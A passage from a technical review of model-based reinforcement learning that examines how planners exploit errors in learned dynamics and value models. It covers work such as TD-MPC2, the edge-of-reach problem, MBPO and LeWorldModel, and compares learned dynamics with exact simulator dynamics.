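| Recorded actions | 0.41 | 27% | 30.1 | 1.9 |
| Proposals | 0.28 | 22% | 23.0 | 1.2 |

Picking at random would find the best of eight plans 12.5% of the time, so the model's scores were useless for choosing among the search's outputs. Some of that loss is probably unavoidable, since eight plans that won the same kind of search may differ little in true quality. But that would not explain why the model overestimated optimised plans by about nine times as much as recorded ones (the optimism column).

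Picking the best of 100 proposals without adjusting them gave an average error of 20.2 at the 720 states, lower than gradient search of any length achieved. Enlarging the search to five times as many starting candidates at the lowest level didn't help either, giving a success rate of 70%, compared with 72% before.

The type of planner also matters. In a simpler maze task, Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, compared the predicted distance to the goal with the distance the simulator produced. The gap grew steadily during gradient search, but there was practically no gap with CEM and the same kind of learned model. A researcher who replaced the dynamics model with the simulator would therefore blame the model for more of the failures under gradient search than under CEM.

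### Optimised actions leave the training data

A dynamics model learns from recorded actions, and nothing in its training limits its errors on other actions, so it tends to make larger errors on unfamiliar plans. Minimising predicted cost alone does not keep a planner close to the recorded actions.

CEM can also move away from the actions an expert would take while lowering the predicted cost. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (Pham and Bera, 2026) shows this in one planning run on Push-T, a task in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block into a target position. CEM reduced the predicted cost to 4.40, below the 4.75 that the model gave to an expert's actions, but the largest action in the plan grew to 2.32 times the expert's largest. The paper presents this run as a representative example, so it shows that the problem occurs but not how often.

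Their repair does not change the dynamics model. It starts the search from a proposal learned from expert data, limits actions to the allowed range, and scores the end of the plan with a second cost as well as the original one. Average success over four tasks rose from 77.5% with CEM to 94.8%. Some of the gain may come from a numerical description of the goal, which the second cost uses and CEM did not have. A learned goal cost can also cause failures, as Section 5 describes.

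In an object-pushing test in *Modeling What Changes* (Thakkar, Shah and Gote, 2026), changing only the dynamics made the difference between complete success and complete failure. A simulated pusher had to move one of three blocks to within 5 cm of a goal. The planner was CEM, with 256 candidates in each of three rounds, and it replanned at every step. It had no learned value function and computed its cost directly from the predicted positions of the block and the pusher.

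The planner succeeded every time with the true simulator, taking about 11 steps, but never succeeded with either of two learned models. Random actions did better than planning with a learned model, succeeding 15% of the time.

The two models failed in different ways. The "dense" model predicts the positions of all blocks at once, and it predicted movements of 5 to 10 cm for blocks that nothing had touched. A planner can exploit this error by choosing actions for which the model predicts that the block will drift to the goal by itself. The "sparse" model first predicts which blocks will move and then how far. In the near-motionless states that came up in planning, it predicted that none would move. Plans then differed only in how close they brought the pusher to the block, so the search had almost no basis for choosing among them. The sparse model failed on unfamiliar states, but not because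 the planner selected for its errors.

Accuracy tests did little to predict the planning failures. On held-out recorded data with three blocks, the sparse model's average error was 0.136 and the dense model's was 0.347, yet both scored zero in planning. Thakkar and colleagues also made an oracle substitution inside the sparse model, giving it the correct list of blocks that would move. Its error on those blocks barely changed (0.312 before, 0.314 after), so they concluded that deciding which blocks move was not the bottleneck. But they measured this on recorded data, and in the states the planner reached, that decision was the part that failed. The test on recorded data could not have revealed this failure, though even perfect decisions might not have made planning succeed, because the predicted movements were poor.

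They then retrained both models on more varied data, mixing 200 scripted episodes with 350 random ones to cover more of the angles from which the planner might approach a block. They also gave the sparse model new inputs that described contact and left out velocity. Its success rate rose to an average of 23% across three training runs (25%, 15% and 30%), which is not significantly better than the 15% from random actions. The dense model's success rate stayed at zero in every run despite the more varied data. Because the sparse model's data and inputs changed together, we can't tell how much each contributed to its small improvement.

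### Training the model on the planner's own plans

If a planner produces plans unlike those in the training data, an obvious fix is to add its plans to the data. Agrawal and colleagues tested this with a gradient planner. They took the start and goal of a recorded expert trajectory, let the planner find actions between them, and ran those actions in the simulator. They then trained the dynamics model on the true outcomes and repeated the cycle. The method adapts DAgger, an older technique in which a policy is trained on an expert's corrections to the policy's behaviour.

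They also tried an adversarial method, which needs no simulator. For each recorded step, it computes the small change to the encoded state and the action that most increases the model's prediction error. They then train the model to predict the recorded next state from the altered input. The table shows success rates in percent.

| Task | Gradient planner, original model | After training on planner-made trajectories | After adversarial training | CEM, original model |
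|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | 76 | 76 | 92 | 92 |
| Wall | 80 | 80 | 96 | 82 |
| PointMaze | 68 | 88 | 98 | 92 |

Planner-made trajectories helped on only one of the three tasks. They did not shrink the gap between predicted and real outcomes, and Agrawal and colleagues concluded that missing data was not necessarily the cause. Adversarial training did shrink the gap. They attribute this to adversarial training smoothing the predicted cost as a function of the actions, which removes many of the false low points where a gradient search gets stuck.

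The adversarial examples are physically inaccurate because they change the action slightly but keep the original next state as the training target. Training on them makes the model less sensitive to small changes in its inputs, and this helped more than training on the true outcomes of the planner's own plans. Replacing the model with the simulator would not have pointed to this repair. Exact dynamics remove both the shortage of data and the jagged cost surface, so the swap would not have shown which one was hurting the planner.

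Planner-made data helped more in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (Sommer and Schilling, 2026). The planner in that paper is a neural network that learns to improve plans by practising inside a frozen dynamics model. Sommer and Schilling examined failures on a task where a robot arm must move a cube, and found that one dynamics model predicted the cube would attach to the arm even when the gripper missed it.

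They ran the trained planner in the simulator, trained the dynamics model further on the results, and then retrained the planner. With the model that had predicted the false grasps, success rose from 92.7% to 95.0%, and the false grasps became much rarer. With a second dynamics model, success rose from 85.3% to 93.3%. Doing nothing succeeds on 56% of these trials because the cube often starts close enough to its goal. Excluding those trials, success rose from 83.4% to 88.6% with the first model and from 66.6% to 84.8% with the second.

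The results may differ because the errors were of different kinds. Recordings of missed grasps directly contradict the prediction that the cube attaches, whereas a jagged cost surface has no single wrong prediction to correct. Sommer and Schilling also retrained the planner and used validation tasks to choose the better of two rounds, so the gains can't all be attributed to the improved dynamics model.

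### The value function and the actions nobody tries

Planners also select for errors in the value function. TD-MPC2, a widely used agent, learns a dynamics model, a reward model, a value function and a policy together. Its planner, MPPI, plans only three steps ahead and works like CEM, but gives better sequences more weight when it averages them. If the reward is the same at every step and $\gamma = 0.99$, the first three rewards make up about 3% of the total return, so the value function supplies the other 97% of a plan's score.

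TD-MPC2's value function $Q(s,a)$ estimates the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy $\pi$ afterwards. For a recorded step from $s$ to $s'$ with reward $r$, it trains towards the target

$$y = r + \gamma\, Q\big(s', \pi(s')\big)$$

This is bootstrapping, because the target for one value estimate contains another. The recorded step comes from the planner, which chooses the agent's actions during training, but the action $\pi(s')$ comes from the policy. If the two would act differently at $s'$, the data may not cover the policy's action there, in which case its value is an extrapolation. Training also pushes the policy towards whichever actions $Q$ rates highest. This again selects for error, because the policy favours overrated actions and their errors enter the target used to train the value function.

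Without a planner, the policy would try the overrated action and get a lower return than predicted, and the action's estimated value would fall. In TD-MPC2 the planner chooses the actions instead, so the error can persist, as in the toy example of Section 2.

Lin and colleagues measured the result by comparing the learned values of starting states with the average return from 100 episodes in which the policy acted alone. TD-MPC2 overestimated the policy's return by 15% on a one-legged standing task with 4 action dimensions. The overestimate was 231% for a trotting dog with 36 dimensions. For a humanoid with 61 dimensions, it was 746% on a sliding task and 2,159% on a running task. With only four tasks, we can't separate the number of dimensions from the difficulty of the task, but the errors on the harder ones are enormous. (Section 4 follows how value errors can grow without limit during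 training.)

Lin and colleagues also argue from theory that the mismatch feeds on itself: value errors widen the performance gap between planner and policy, and a wider gap means more different actions. One of their theorems says that two policies must differ at some state by at least

$$\frac{(1-\gamma)^2}{2R_{\max}}\,\left|J^{\pi} - J^{\pi'}\right|$$

where the difference between policies is half the sum of the absolute differences in their action probabilities, and $J$ is the return. This guarantees very little. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards between 0 and 1, the largest possible gap in return is 100, and even then the theorem only requires a difference of 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1. The measured overestimates are much better evidence than the theorem.

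The mismatch can also make values too low. In *Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025) note that TD-MPC2's value function estimates the return of the policy, which is often much weaker than the planner. *Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) reports scores for trained TD-MPC2 agents. On a humanoid running task, the policy alone scored 65 and the planner 344. On a dog running task, the scores were 89 and 358. Even a perfectly accurate estimate of the policy's return would therefore be far too low for good actions, because the planner will do better than the policy from there. Wang and colleagues infer the underestimate from the performance gap and don't measure it directly.

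The same learned value can be too high for the policy and too low for the planner. Suppose that from some state the policy would collect 100 and the planner 300. A learned value of 200 is twice the policy's return but only two thirds of the planner's. The direction of the error therefore depends on whether the policy or the planner acts next. Switching to exact dynamics also affects the error, because it changes what the planner does.

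### Repairing the mismatch

Lin and colleagues keep TD-MPC2's value learning and change how the policy trains. The policy still moves towards actions with high values, but it pays a penalty for actions that the planner was unlikely to take. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_\pi = -\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[Q(s,a) - \alpha \log \pi(a\mid s) + \beta \log \mu(a\mid s)\right]$$

where $\mu$ is the planner's action distribution, saved when the agent collected the data. The $\alpha$ term keeps the policy varied, and the $\beta$ term keeps it close to the planner. The change takes fewer than ten lines of code. It greatly reduced the overestimates on all four tasks and more than doubled TD-MPC2's average score on a set of humanoid tasks. On seven other tasks with many action dimensions, the average gain was slight.

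Wang and colleagues go further with BMPC, an agent whose policy only imitates the planner and does not use the value function. The value function learns the return of this policy, which performs almost as well as the planner. Stored planner actions go out of date as the agent improves, so BMPC replans some old states, equivalent to 0.8% of the training samples, and saves the new actions. On seven hard locomotion tasks, it reached a good score after 90,000 steps on average, compared with 360,000 for TD-MPC2.

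The two repairs are similar. When Lin and colleagues dropped the value term and trained the policy purely by imitation, it did almost as well on the two tasks they tried. One difference is that BMPC computes its value targets with the learned dynamics and reward models, so errors in those models carry over into the value function. Wang and colleagues compute these targets only one step ahead because longer rollouts would accumulate too much error.

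A better policy could help by supplying better candidates to the planner or by giving the value function a better policy to learn from. Wang and colleagues tested these effects separately on the dog and humanoid running tasks. They first added an imitating policy to TD-MPC2 only to supply candidates, while the value function kept learning from the old policy. Performance did not improve, nor did it improve when both policies supplied candidates. It improved only when the imitating policy replaced the old one in value learning. Lin and colleagues' results alone couldn't establish that the change in value learning was responsible, because their repair changes the policy in both roles. The overestimates alone couldn't establish it either, since a uniform overestimate does no harm (Section 2).

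Spieler and Behnke change the planner instead. Their method, Dream-MPC, starts from five plans suggested by the policy and improves each with one gradient step. It also penalizes plans on which the agent's value networks disagree. Each decision takes 15 model evaluations, compared with 9,216 for MPPI. They put this planner into agents that had already trained with MPPI, which amounts to replacing the planner while the other parts stay frozen. The table gives average scores.

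| Trained agent | Benchmark | Policy alone | MPPI | Dream-MPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2 | DeepMind Control | 367 | 657 | 433 |
| TD-MPC2 | HumanoidBench | 224 | 761 | 379 |
| TD-MPC2 | Meta-World | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| BMPC | DeepMind Control | 706 | 711 | 725 |
| BMPC | HumanoidBench | 428 | 769 | 874 |
| BMPC | Meta-World | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.79 |

Which planner works better depends on the agent. On HumanoidBench, replacing MPPI with Dream-MPC lowers TD-MPC2's score by 382 points and raises BMPC's by 105. Spieler and Behnke attribute this to the policies: BMPC's policy provides good plans and leads to better value estimates, so a small search is enough, while TD-MPC2's weak policy leaves more for a broad search to improve. On Meta-World, BMPC's policy did better with no planner than with MPPI, but that difference could be chance, since there were only three trained agents per task.

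The disagreement penalty's results are more puzzling. When Spieler and Behnke added it to TD-MPC2's own planner, the average score on HumanoidBench fell from 761 to 166. Nearly all of the drop came from Reach, one of the eight tasks, where the score fell from 5,037 to 399. The other seven averaged 150 before and 133 after. With BMPC, the score on Reach also fell, from 4,125 to 2,279, but the average on the other seven rose from 289 to 370.

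A penalty can only lower scores, so it increases the error wherever values are already too low. But the formula suggests another cause. The penalty multiplies the average of the value estimates by their standard deviation, so if all rewards were ten times larger, the penalty would be a hundred times larger. Returns on Reach are larger than on any other task in the set, by a factor of about 21 for TD-MPC2 and 8 for BMPC, so the penalty there probably outweighs the values it is supposed to adjust.

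## How exact dynamics can make value estimates explode

The value errors in Section 3 persisted because the agent rarely tried the actions it overrated. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent never tries them in the real environment during training, because it learns from a fixed set of recordings of another policy. In *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) retrained such agents with exact dynamics, and the score on one walking task fell from 115.2 to 7.7.

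### Training on short imagined rollouts

The bootstrapped targets of Section 3 are a particular problem here because they can depend on the values of actions that never appear in the recordings. With a dynamics model, the agent can try those actions and learn from the predicted outcomes, which seems to solve the problem.

Many offline model-based methods follow a recipe taken from MBPO, the Dyna-style method mentioned in Section 1:

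1. Train an ensemble of dynamics models on the recordings.
2. Pick recorded states at random and let the current policy act in the model for $k$ steps from each one.
3. Train the value function and the policy on a mixture of these imagined steps and the recorded ones, then return to step 2.

Prediction errors build up over a rollout, so $k$ is small, often between one and five.

The recipe often fails as it stands, and researchers blamed errors in the dynamics model. Their remedy was to lower the reward wherever the model seems unsure of itself. In *MOPO* (2020), each model $i$ in the ensemble predicts a mean and a spread $\Sigma_i$ for the next state and reward, and the agent trains on

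$$\tilde{r}(s,a) = \hat{r}(s,a) - \lambda \max_i \left\|\Sigma_i(s,a)\right\|$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Later methods measure uncertainty differently. MOBILE, for example, uses the disagreement between the value targets that the ensemble's members produce.

The theory behind the penalty makes a clear prediction about exact dynamics. If the uncertainty estimate $u(s,a)$ is never smaller than the model's true error, and $\lambda$ is large enough, the learned policy $\hat{\pi}$ satisfies

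$$J(\hat{\pi}) \ge \max_{\pi}\left[J(\pi) - 2\lambda\,\epsilon_u(\pi)\right]$$

where $J$ is the real return and $\epsilon_u(\pi)$ is the average of $u$ over the states and actions that policy $\pi$ meets in the model. With perfect dynamics, $u$ is zero everywhere and $\hat{\pi}$ is the best possible policy. But the theorem assumes that the agent finds the best policy for the penalised model, as it might if its rollouts ran to the end of the task. In practice they stop after a few steps, and a learned value stands in for everything that follows.

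### Values that nothing corrects

Sims and colleagues call a state edge-of-reach if a rollout can reach it on its last step but no policy could reach it sooner. The agent never takes an imagined action from such a state, so training uses the state's value in the targets for other states but never corrects it.

An agent moves along a line of positions 0, 1, 2 and so on. At each step it can stay or move one position left or right, though not below 0. A step that begins at position 0 earns a reward of 1, and any other step earns nothing. The discount factor is $\gamma = 0.9$. The best policy is to walk to 0 and stay there, which makes position 0 worth $1/(1-0.9) = 10$, position 1 worth 9 and position 2 worth 8.1.

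Suppose the recordings contain only position 0 and $k = 2$. A rollout can reach position 1 on its first step but position 2 only on its second, so position 2 is edge-of-reach. If the value function happens to rate position 2 at 50, training produces these estimates:

| Position | True value | Learned value | Preferred move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.1 | 50 (never updated) | never trained |
| 1 | 9 | 0 + 0.9 × 50 = 45 | right |
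| 0 | 10 | 1 + 0.9 × 45 = 41.5 | right |

The agent now walks away from the only position that gives a reward, even though every predicted movement and reward in the example is correct. Longer training would not help, because no rollout ever continues from position 2.

Each step back only multiplies the error by $\gamma$. At the more common $\gamma = 0.99$, about 95% of an error at the end of a five-step rollout still reaches its first state.

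The estimates can also grow without limit. A neural network does not store a separate number for each position, so raising the value of position 1 tends to raise the value of position 2 as well. Suppose the network's value for position 2 is always 1.2 times its value for position 1. Each update then multiplies the value of position 1 by $0.9 \times 1.2 = 1.08$, and after 100 updates it is about 2,200 times as large. If the ratio were 1.05, the factor would be 0.945 and the false value would shrink toward zero.

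An uncertainty penalty can stop this by accident. The recordings contain nothing beyond position 0, so an ensemble would probably have high uncertainty about the move from 1 to 2. A penalty of 40 on that move would cut its estimated value from 45 to 5, and the agent would prefer to walk back for 9. The penalty would work even if the ensemble's predictions about position 2 were right.

### Exact dynamics on the D4RL benchmark

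Sims and colleagues tested this on D4RL, a benchmark of recordings from simulated robots. A score of 0 corresponds to a random policy and 100 to an expert. The "medium" recordings come from a partly trained policy, the "mixed" ones from an agent's whole training history up to a certain level of performance, and the "medium-expert" ones from both a partly trained policy and a fully trained one.

In this retrained swap, the policy and value function learned from scratch on rollouts from the simulator, so the collapse did not come from applying an old value function to unfamiliar states. The exact model has no uncertainty, so the penalty is zero in MOPO, MOBILE and similar methods, and one set of runs with exact dynamics represents them all. The last two columns are for RAVL, a repair that Sims and colleagues propose.

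| Recordings | MOBILE, learned dynamics | Exact dynamics, penalty zero | RAVL, learned dynamics | RAVL, exact dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 78.7 | 76.4 |
| HalfCheetah mixed | 71.7 | 72.2 | 74.9 | 77.3 |
| HalfCheetah medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 | 102.1 | 109.3 |
| Hopper medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 90.6 | 101.6 |
| Hopper mixed | 103.9 | 71.5 | 103.1 | 101.1 |
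| Hopper medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 110.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker2d medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 86.3 | 101.2 |
| Walker2d mixed | 89.9 | 7.9 | 83.0 | 86.4 |
| Walker2d medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 115.5 | 103.5 |

Exact dynamics ruined the agent's performance on all three Walker2d datasets and two of the three Hopper datasets, but its score on HalfCheetah medium fell only slightly. The paper lists that fall as 7%, which doesn't match its own scores, and gives an identical result for HalfCheetah mixed. One entry may be an error, but the fall is small either way. It is unclear why exact dynamics did so little harm on HalfCheetah. Broader recordings should leave fewer states at the edge, which fits the milder fall on Hopper mixed but not the collapse on Walker2d mixed.

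On Walker2d medium-expert, Sims and colleagues also tested intermediate models by blending the learned and exact models' predicted next states and rewards in varying proportions. They used MOPO and retuned $\lambda$ for each blend. Performance collapsed as the blend approached the true dynamics. Blending in more of the exact model also shrinks the spread of the ensemble's predictions, so the penalty can fade as accuracy rises. A larger $\lambda$ can compensate for this at intermediate blends, but not with the exact model, where the spread is zero and the penalty is therefore zero for any $\lambda$.

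Sims and colleagues ran the recipe with learned dynamics and no penalty to check whether the learned model's errors could be causing the values to explode after all. On Walker2d medium-expert, the value estimates passed $10^{10}$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a true value that large would need rewards of about $10^8$ per step. The model's predicted rewards averaged 3.96, the same as the real ones, so inflated rewards did not cause the explosion.

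### Correcting 0.4% of the states

The direct test of the mechanism used a much simpler task, in which each action is added to the position of a point on a plane. The dynamics were exact and there was no penalty. Rollouts began inside a square and lasted 10 steps, although a full episode lasted 30.

The agent improved for about 25 rounds of training. Then its policy began to favour actions it had never tried, and after about 160 rounds it was reaching edge-of-reach states. From then on, its value estimates grew without limit. The final policy headed for an arbitrary edge-of-reach state regardless of reward.

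Sims and colleagues then repeated the training but supplied the correct values at edge-of-reach states, which made up only 0.4% of the states used. The agent learned the task. Since the dynamics, the rollout length and the absence of a penalty were the same in both runs, the difference must come from the value errors at those few states. (Section 8 returns to correcting selected states as a general test.)

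Nobody can supply correct values on a real task, so RAVL (reach-aware value learning) uses pessimism instead. It trains an ensemble of value functions, usually ten, and computes each target from the lowest estimate:

$$y = r + \gamma \min_{i} Q_i\big(s', \pi(s')\big)$$

The value functions tend to agree where training has corrected them and disagree elsewhere, so the minimum of their estimates is low mainly at edge-of-reach states. An extra training term keeps the ensemble's members from becoming too similar. RAVL does not penalize uncertain dynamics.

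Averaged over the nine datasets, exact dynamics lowered the penalty-based agent's score by about 58 points, from 96.7 to 38.5, but raised RAVL's by about 2, from 93.8 to 96.0. If we treat the move to RAVL as the second change in Section 2's formula, the interaction is $96.0 - 38.5 - 93.8 + 96.7$, or about 60 points. RAVL's figure is the better guide to how much the model's errors lower scores on these tasks, though Sims and colleagues retuned the strength of the extra training term for the exact dynamics.

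### The swap also removed the penalty

In the penalty-based agent, the swap made two changes at once. It made the dynamics exact, and it set the penalty to zero. Separating their effects takes four kinds of run, and Sims and colleagues report three of them for Walker2d medium-expert:

| | With penalty | Without penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Learned dynamics | 115.2 | Poor score, exploding values |
| Exact dynamics | No run | 7.7 |

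Removing the penalty is enough to cause the collapse even with the learned model (top row), and exact dynamics do not prevent it (right-hand column). So the fall from 115.2 to 7.7 is not evidence that accuracy itself does harm. The common summary that these methods "fail with perfect models" is true but easy to misread.

A researcher could fill the empty cell by taking next states and rewards from the simulator while still subtracting the penalty computed by the learned ensemble. If the score stayed near 115, losing the penalty would explain the whole fall. If it dropped sharply, either accurate dynamics do harm in some other way or the old penalty no longer suits the agent. Varying $\lambda$ would help distinguish these two explanations.

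Another useful run would keep the dynamics exact and the penalty at zero but let rollouts continue to the end of the episode. This should work, because it is close to the ordinary online training in the simulator that produced the expert policies behind these recordings. The short rollouts and the penalty were both precautions against model errors. The swap removed the penalty but kept the short rollouts, even though exact dynamics had made them unnecessary. A team with a perfect model would probably not train this way, but the experiment does show the risk of improving the model while leaving every other setting unchanged.

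Sims and colleagues also argue that the penalties in earlier methods worked mainly by keeping agents away from edge-of-reach states. They found that MOPO's penalty is higher where RAVL's value functions disagree more, with correlations of 0.27 to 0.49 on three datasets. These correlations are modest and would be expected even if the argument were wrong, since both quantities rise with distance from the recordings. The collapse of the unpenalised agent is stronger evidence, because its model predicted rewards accurately.

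Older results suggest that the penalty matters less consistently than the Walker2d runs imply. *MOPO* compared its agent with MBPO, which is roughly the same agent without the penalty, on 12 earlier D4RL datasets. The penalty helped on 11 of them and raised the average score from 23.5 to 36.7. On Walker2d medium-expert, the agent scored 44.6 with the penalty and 7.6 without it. The exception was Hopper medium-expert, where it scored 23.7 with the penalty and 56.0 without it. An unpenalised agent with short rollouts therefore often does badly but does not always collapse.

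### Longer rollouts without a penalty

If short rollouts are the problem, lengthening them should help even when the dynamics are learned. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* with NEUBAY, an agent that uses no uncertainty penalty. They point out that the learned value at the end of a rollout counts for less as the rollout gets longer, as in the planner's score in Section 1. At $\gamma = 0.99$, that value's weight falls from 95% after 5 steps to 53% after 64 and 0.6% after 512.

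NEUBAY limits the build-up of dynamics errors by ending a rollout when the predictions of its 100 dynamics models differ too much. It bases the threshold on how much those predictions differ on the recordings. Using the largest difference found there gives the longest rollouts, often hundreds of steps, while using the 90th percentile gives much shorter ones.

| Disagreement at which rollouts stop | Average score, 12 D4RL tasks | Average score, 9 NeoRL tasks |
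|---|---|---|
| Highest on the recordings | 80.1 | 64.7 |
| 99.9th percentile | 69.6 | 58.8 |
| 99th percentile | 45.1 | 36.3 |
| 90th percentile | 22.5 | 16.7 |

NeoRL is a similar benchmark with a narrower range of recorded behaviour. At the 90th percentile, scores were close to zero on 16 datasets, and the value estimates in those runs were far too high. Model errors don't easily explain these results, because a stricter threshold should keep the agent where its model is most accurate. Bootstrapping at the ends of short rollouts could explain them.

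Ni and colleagues tuned other settings for the longest rollouts and reused them for the shorter ones, so retuning for the shorter rollouts might recover some of the loss. The threshold changes which states the agent trains on as well as the rollout length.

With long rollouts, a small penalty made almost no difference to the D4RL average, and the strongest one cut it to 57.4. But on Hopper medium, adding a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. Long rollouts do not replace the penalty on every task, perhaps because on some it does protect the agent from a bad model.

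A related method, ADM-v2, runs its learned model to the end of the episode and keeps a penalty. Ni and colleagues report that its longest rollouts helped most with a strong penalty and could do harm with a weak one. This fits the trade-off between value errors and dynamics errors in Section 2.

### When the agent keeps collecting data

Sims and colleagues' result seems to contradict a claim in *Diminishing Return of Value Expansion Methods* (Palenicek, Lutter and colleagues, 2024). Its experiments cover methods that use a model to compute value targets, which gain little from exact dynamics (Section 6). It excludes methods that train on model-generated data, on the grounds that "they can arbitrarily benefit from a perfect dynamics model". The reasoning is that these methods treat imagined and real steps alike, so an exact model would be as good as unlimited real experience.

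Offline, each exact step is as good as a real one, but all the steps lie within $k$ moves of a recorded state. An agent that trains online can visit states beyond that range. In the number-line example, it would walk to position 2, find no reward and store the experience. Later rollouts could start from position 2, and training could correct its value. Position 3 might then look attractive, so false values could even encourage exploration for a while. Sims and colleagues suggest studying this effect.

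Exact-model runs of this online kind do exist. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2025), in *Stealing That Free Lunch*, compared MBPO with soft actor-critic (SAC), the model-free method that MBPO reduces to without model-generated data. MBPO generally matched or beat SAC on six tasks from OpenAI Gym, the benchmark on which it became known. It did worse than SAC on the DeepMind Control Suite, which has similar tasks and the same physics engine. On six of the 15 tasks there, it never improved on a random policy. A search over 174 combinations of settings on two of those tasks found none that worked reliably.

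They then replaced the learned model with the simulator on six Control Suite tasks. MBPO's rollouts were one step long and started from states the agent had visited. Unlike in the offline experiments, the swap helped, allowing MBPO to learn where it had previously failed completely. But on four of the six tasks, MBPO still did not consistently learn faster than SAC. Unlimited exact one-step experience helped less than Palenicek and colleagues' argument would suggest.

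The gain from the simulator does not show that the dynamics were at fault, because the simulator also supplied exact rewards. In a follow-up, *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL*, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2025) traced the failure on a humanoid standing-up task partly to predicted rewards. MBPO's model learns changes in state and rewards through one shared loss. Their scales differed so much that the model learned the rewards poorly and predicted them to be near zero. Because 95% of the value function's training data came from the model, its value estimates were far too low, the opposite of the offline explosion.

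Their repair puts the rewards and states on comparable scales and has the model predict the next state directly instead of the change. With both adjustments, MBPO beat SAC on five of the seven tasks classed as failures in the follow-up. Either adjustment alone left returns low, an example of masking inside a single learned model. Two MBPO variants that filter or reject uncertain predictions also failed on the standing task until they received the same repair.

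The two tasks that the repair did not fix both involve a hopping robot. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil suspect its contact sensor, whose readings change suddenly and are hard for the model to predict. Removing the sensor let MBPO match SAC on one of the tasks but not the other. The earlier exact-model runs suggest that the sensor isn't the only cause, because MBPO fell short of SAC on hopping even when the simulator predicted the sensor's readings perfectly. Part of the problem may be how MBPO trains its policy and value function. Resetting those networks periodically helped MBPO on several tasks, although SAC with the same resets did even better.

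Fresh data is the most likely reason exact dynamics helped online and not offline, though the two sets of experiments also used different tasks and settings. MBPO has no uncertainty penalty for exact dynamics to remove, which could account for part of the contrast with MOBILE. But that can't explain why unpenalised agents with exact dynamics learned online and collapsed on most of the offline Hopper and Walker2d datasets. A direct test would run MBPO online with exact dynamics, stop adding new experience partway through and keep training. If the value estimates then began to explode, the fresh data had been preventing this.

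## Exact dynamics with a learned goal cost: two diagnoses of one planner

A planner with a fixed goal cost cannot correct errors in that cost during a task, whereas an agent that keeps collecting data can correct a false value by visiting the state. Two studies from 2026 tested the same fixed-cost planner with the true simulator in place of its learned dynamics model, and both found that success on one simple task fell. One study attributed the drop to the search, and the other attributed it to the cost.

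### The shared planner

Both studies used LeWorldModel (LeWM), which learns an image encoder and a dynamics model together and plans with CEM. It usually uses the settings from Section 1 (300 candidates in each of 30 rounds), and its goal cost is the squared distance between two encodings. A plan has five model steps of five actions each, for a total of 25 actions. After the last round, the planner executes the average of the 30 sequences it kept, rather than the single best one, and then plans again.

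Let $\hat{z}$ be the predicted encoding of a plan's end state, $z$ the encoding of the image that the plan would really lead to, and $z_g$ the encoding of the goal image. The predicted and real costs are

$$\hat{C} = \|\hat{z} - z_g\|^2, \qquad C = \|z - z_g\|^2$$

Errors in the dynamics model can make the predicted cost rank plans differently from the real cost. The encoder can also place states at misleading distances, so that the real cost doesn't rank plans by their true progress towards the goal. Exact dynamics make $\hat{z} = z$, which removes only the prediction problem. *CARE-WM* (2026) points out that CEM with exact rollouts still uses the encoder's ordering of the end states.

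### An empty candidate pool

Gao, Han and colleagues (2026), in *IMWM*, ran the planner on two tasks, with 600 episodes of each. In Two-Room, an agent must go through a doorway to reach a place in the next room. In OGBench-Cube, a robot arm must move a cube. Exact dynamics lowered success on Two-Room from 87.7% to 85.5% but raised it on Cube from 66.2% to 76.8%.

To find out why so many episodes still failed, Gao and colleagues logged the pool of 300 candidate plans from each of the two times the planner ran in an episode, and checked whether any would reach the goal. In 86 of the 87 failed Two-Room episodes, neither pool contained a plan that would. The same was true of 127 of the 139 failures on Cube. When a pool did contain a goal-reaching plan, the cost ranked one first 99.6% of the time on Two-Room and 95.6% of the time on Cube. They concluded that the cost could be used to pick out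 a good plan, but the search had failed to supply one.

They also proved a theorem about such searches. Suppose that only action sequences within a distance $\varepsilon$ of some hidden target succeed, and that the cost is 0 for those and the same positive number for all others. If the target is equally likely to be anywhere in a unit cube of $m$ dimensions, a planner that tries $n$ sequences and then outputs one finds a success with probability at most

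$$(n+1)\, c_m\, \varepsilon^m$$

where $c_m$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1. In 50 dimensions (two numbers for each of 25 actions), this is tiny for any small $\varepsilon$, however accurate the dynamics.

The theorem shows that a perfect model does not guarantee success, but it assumes a cost with only two values, which gives the planner no information until a candidate succeeds. LeWM's cost varies from one end state to the next, and CEM uses those differences to decide where to sample in the next round, though they may not lead it towards the goal.

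### A cost with valleys in the wrong places

You, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold*, examined the cost without any planning. They placed the Two-Room agent at 1,882 positions, encoded each image and computed its cost for a given goal. In one example, the cost ranked positions accurately within 12 pixels of the goal (a rank correlation of 0.91 with walking distance), but over the whole map the correlation was −0.17. The cost was also low in some areas far from the goal. Three failed episodes ended at positions with costs in the lowest 5%, 30% and 3% on the map, while the agent was still 83 to 109 pixels' walk from its goal.

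To replace the cost, they encode 5,000 training images and link two images if each is among the other's 15 nearest neighbours. The new cost is the length of the shortest path through these links from the plan's end state to the goal, or the direct distance if the two are close. Two positions on opposite sides of a wall may have similar encodings, but if no link crosses the wall, the path between them has to go through the doorway.

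You et al. then tested each cost with both learned and exact dynamics, using 100 start–goal pairs in each setting. They took each pair from a recording, with the goal a fixed number of steps after the start. The table gives success rates in percent, and the last column gives the interaction, calculated with Section 2's formula.

| Task | Steps to goal | Old cost, learned dynamics | Old cost, exact dynamics | Graph cost, learned dynamics | Graph cost, exact dynamics | Interaction |
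|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-Room | 25 | 92 | 84 | 100 | 100 | 8 |
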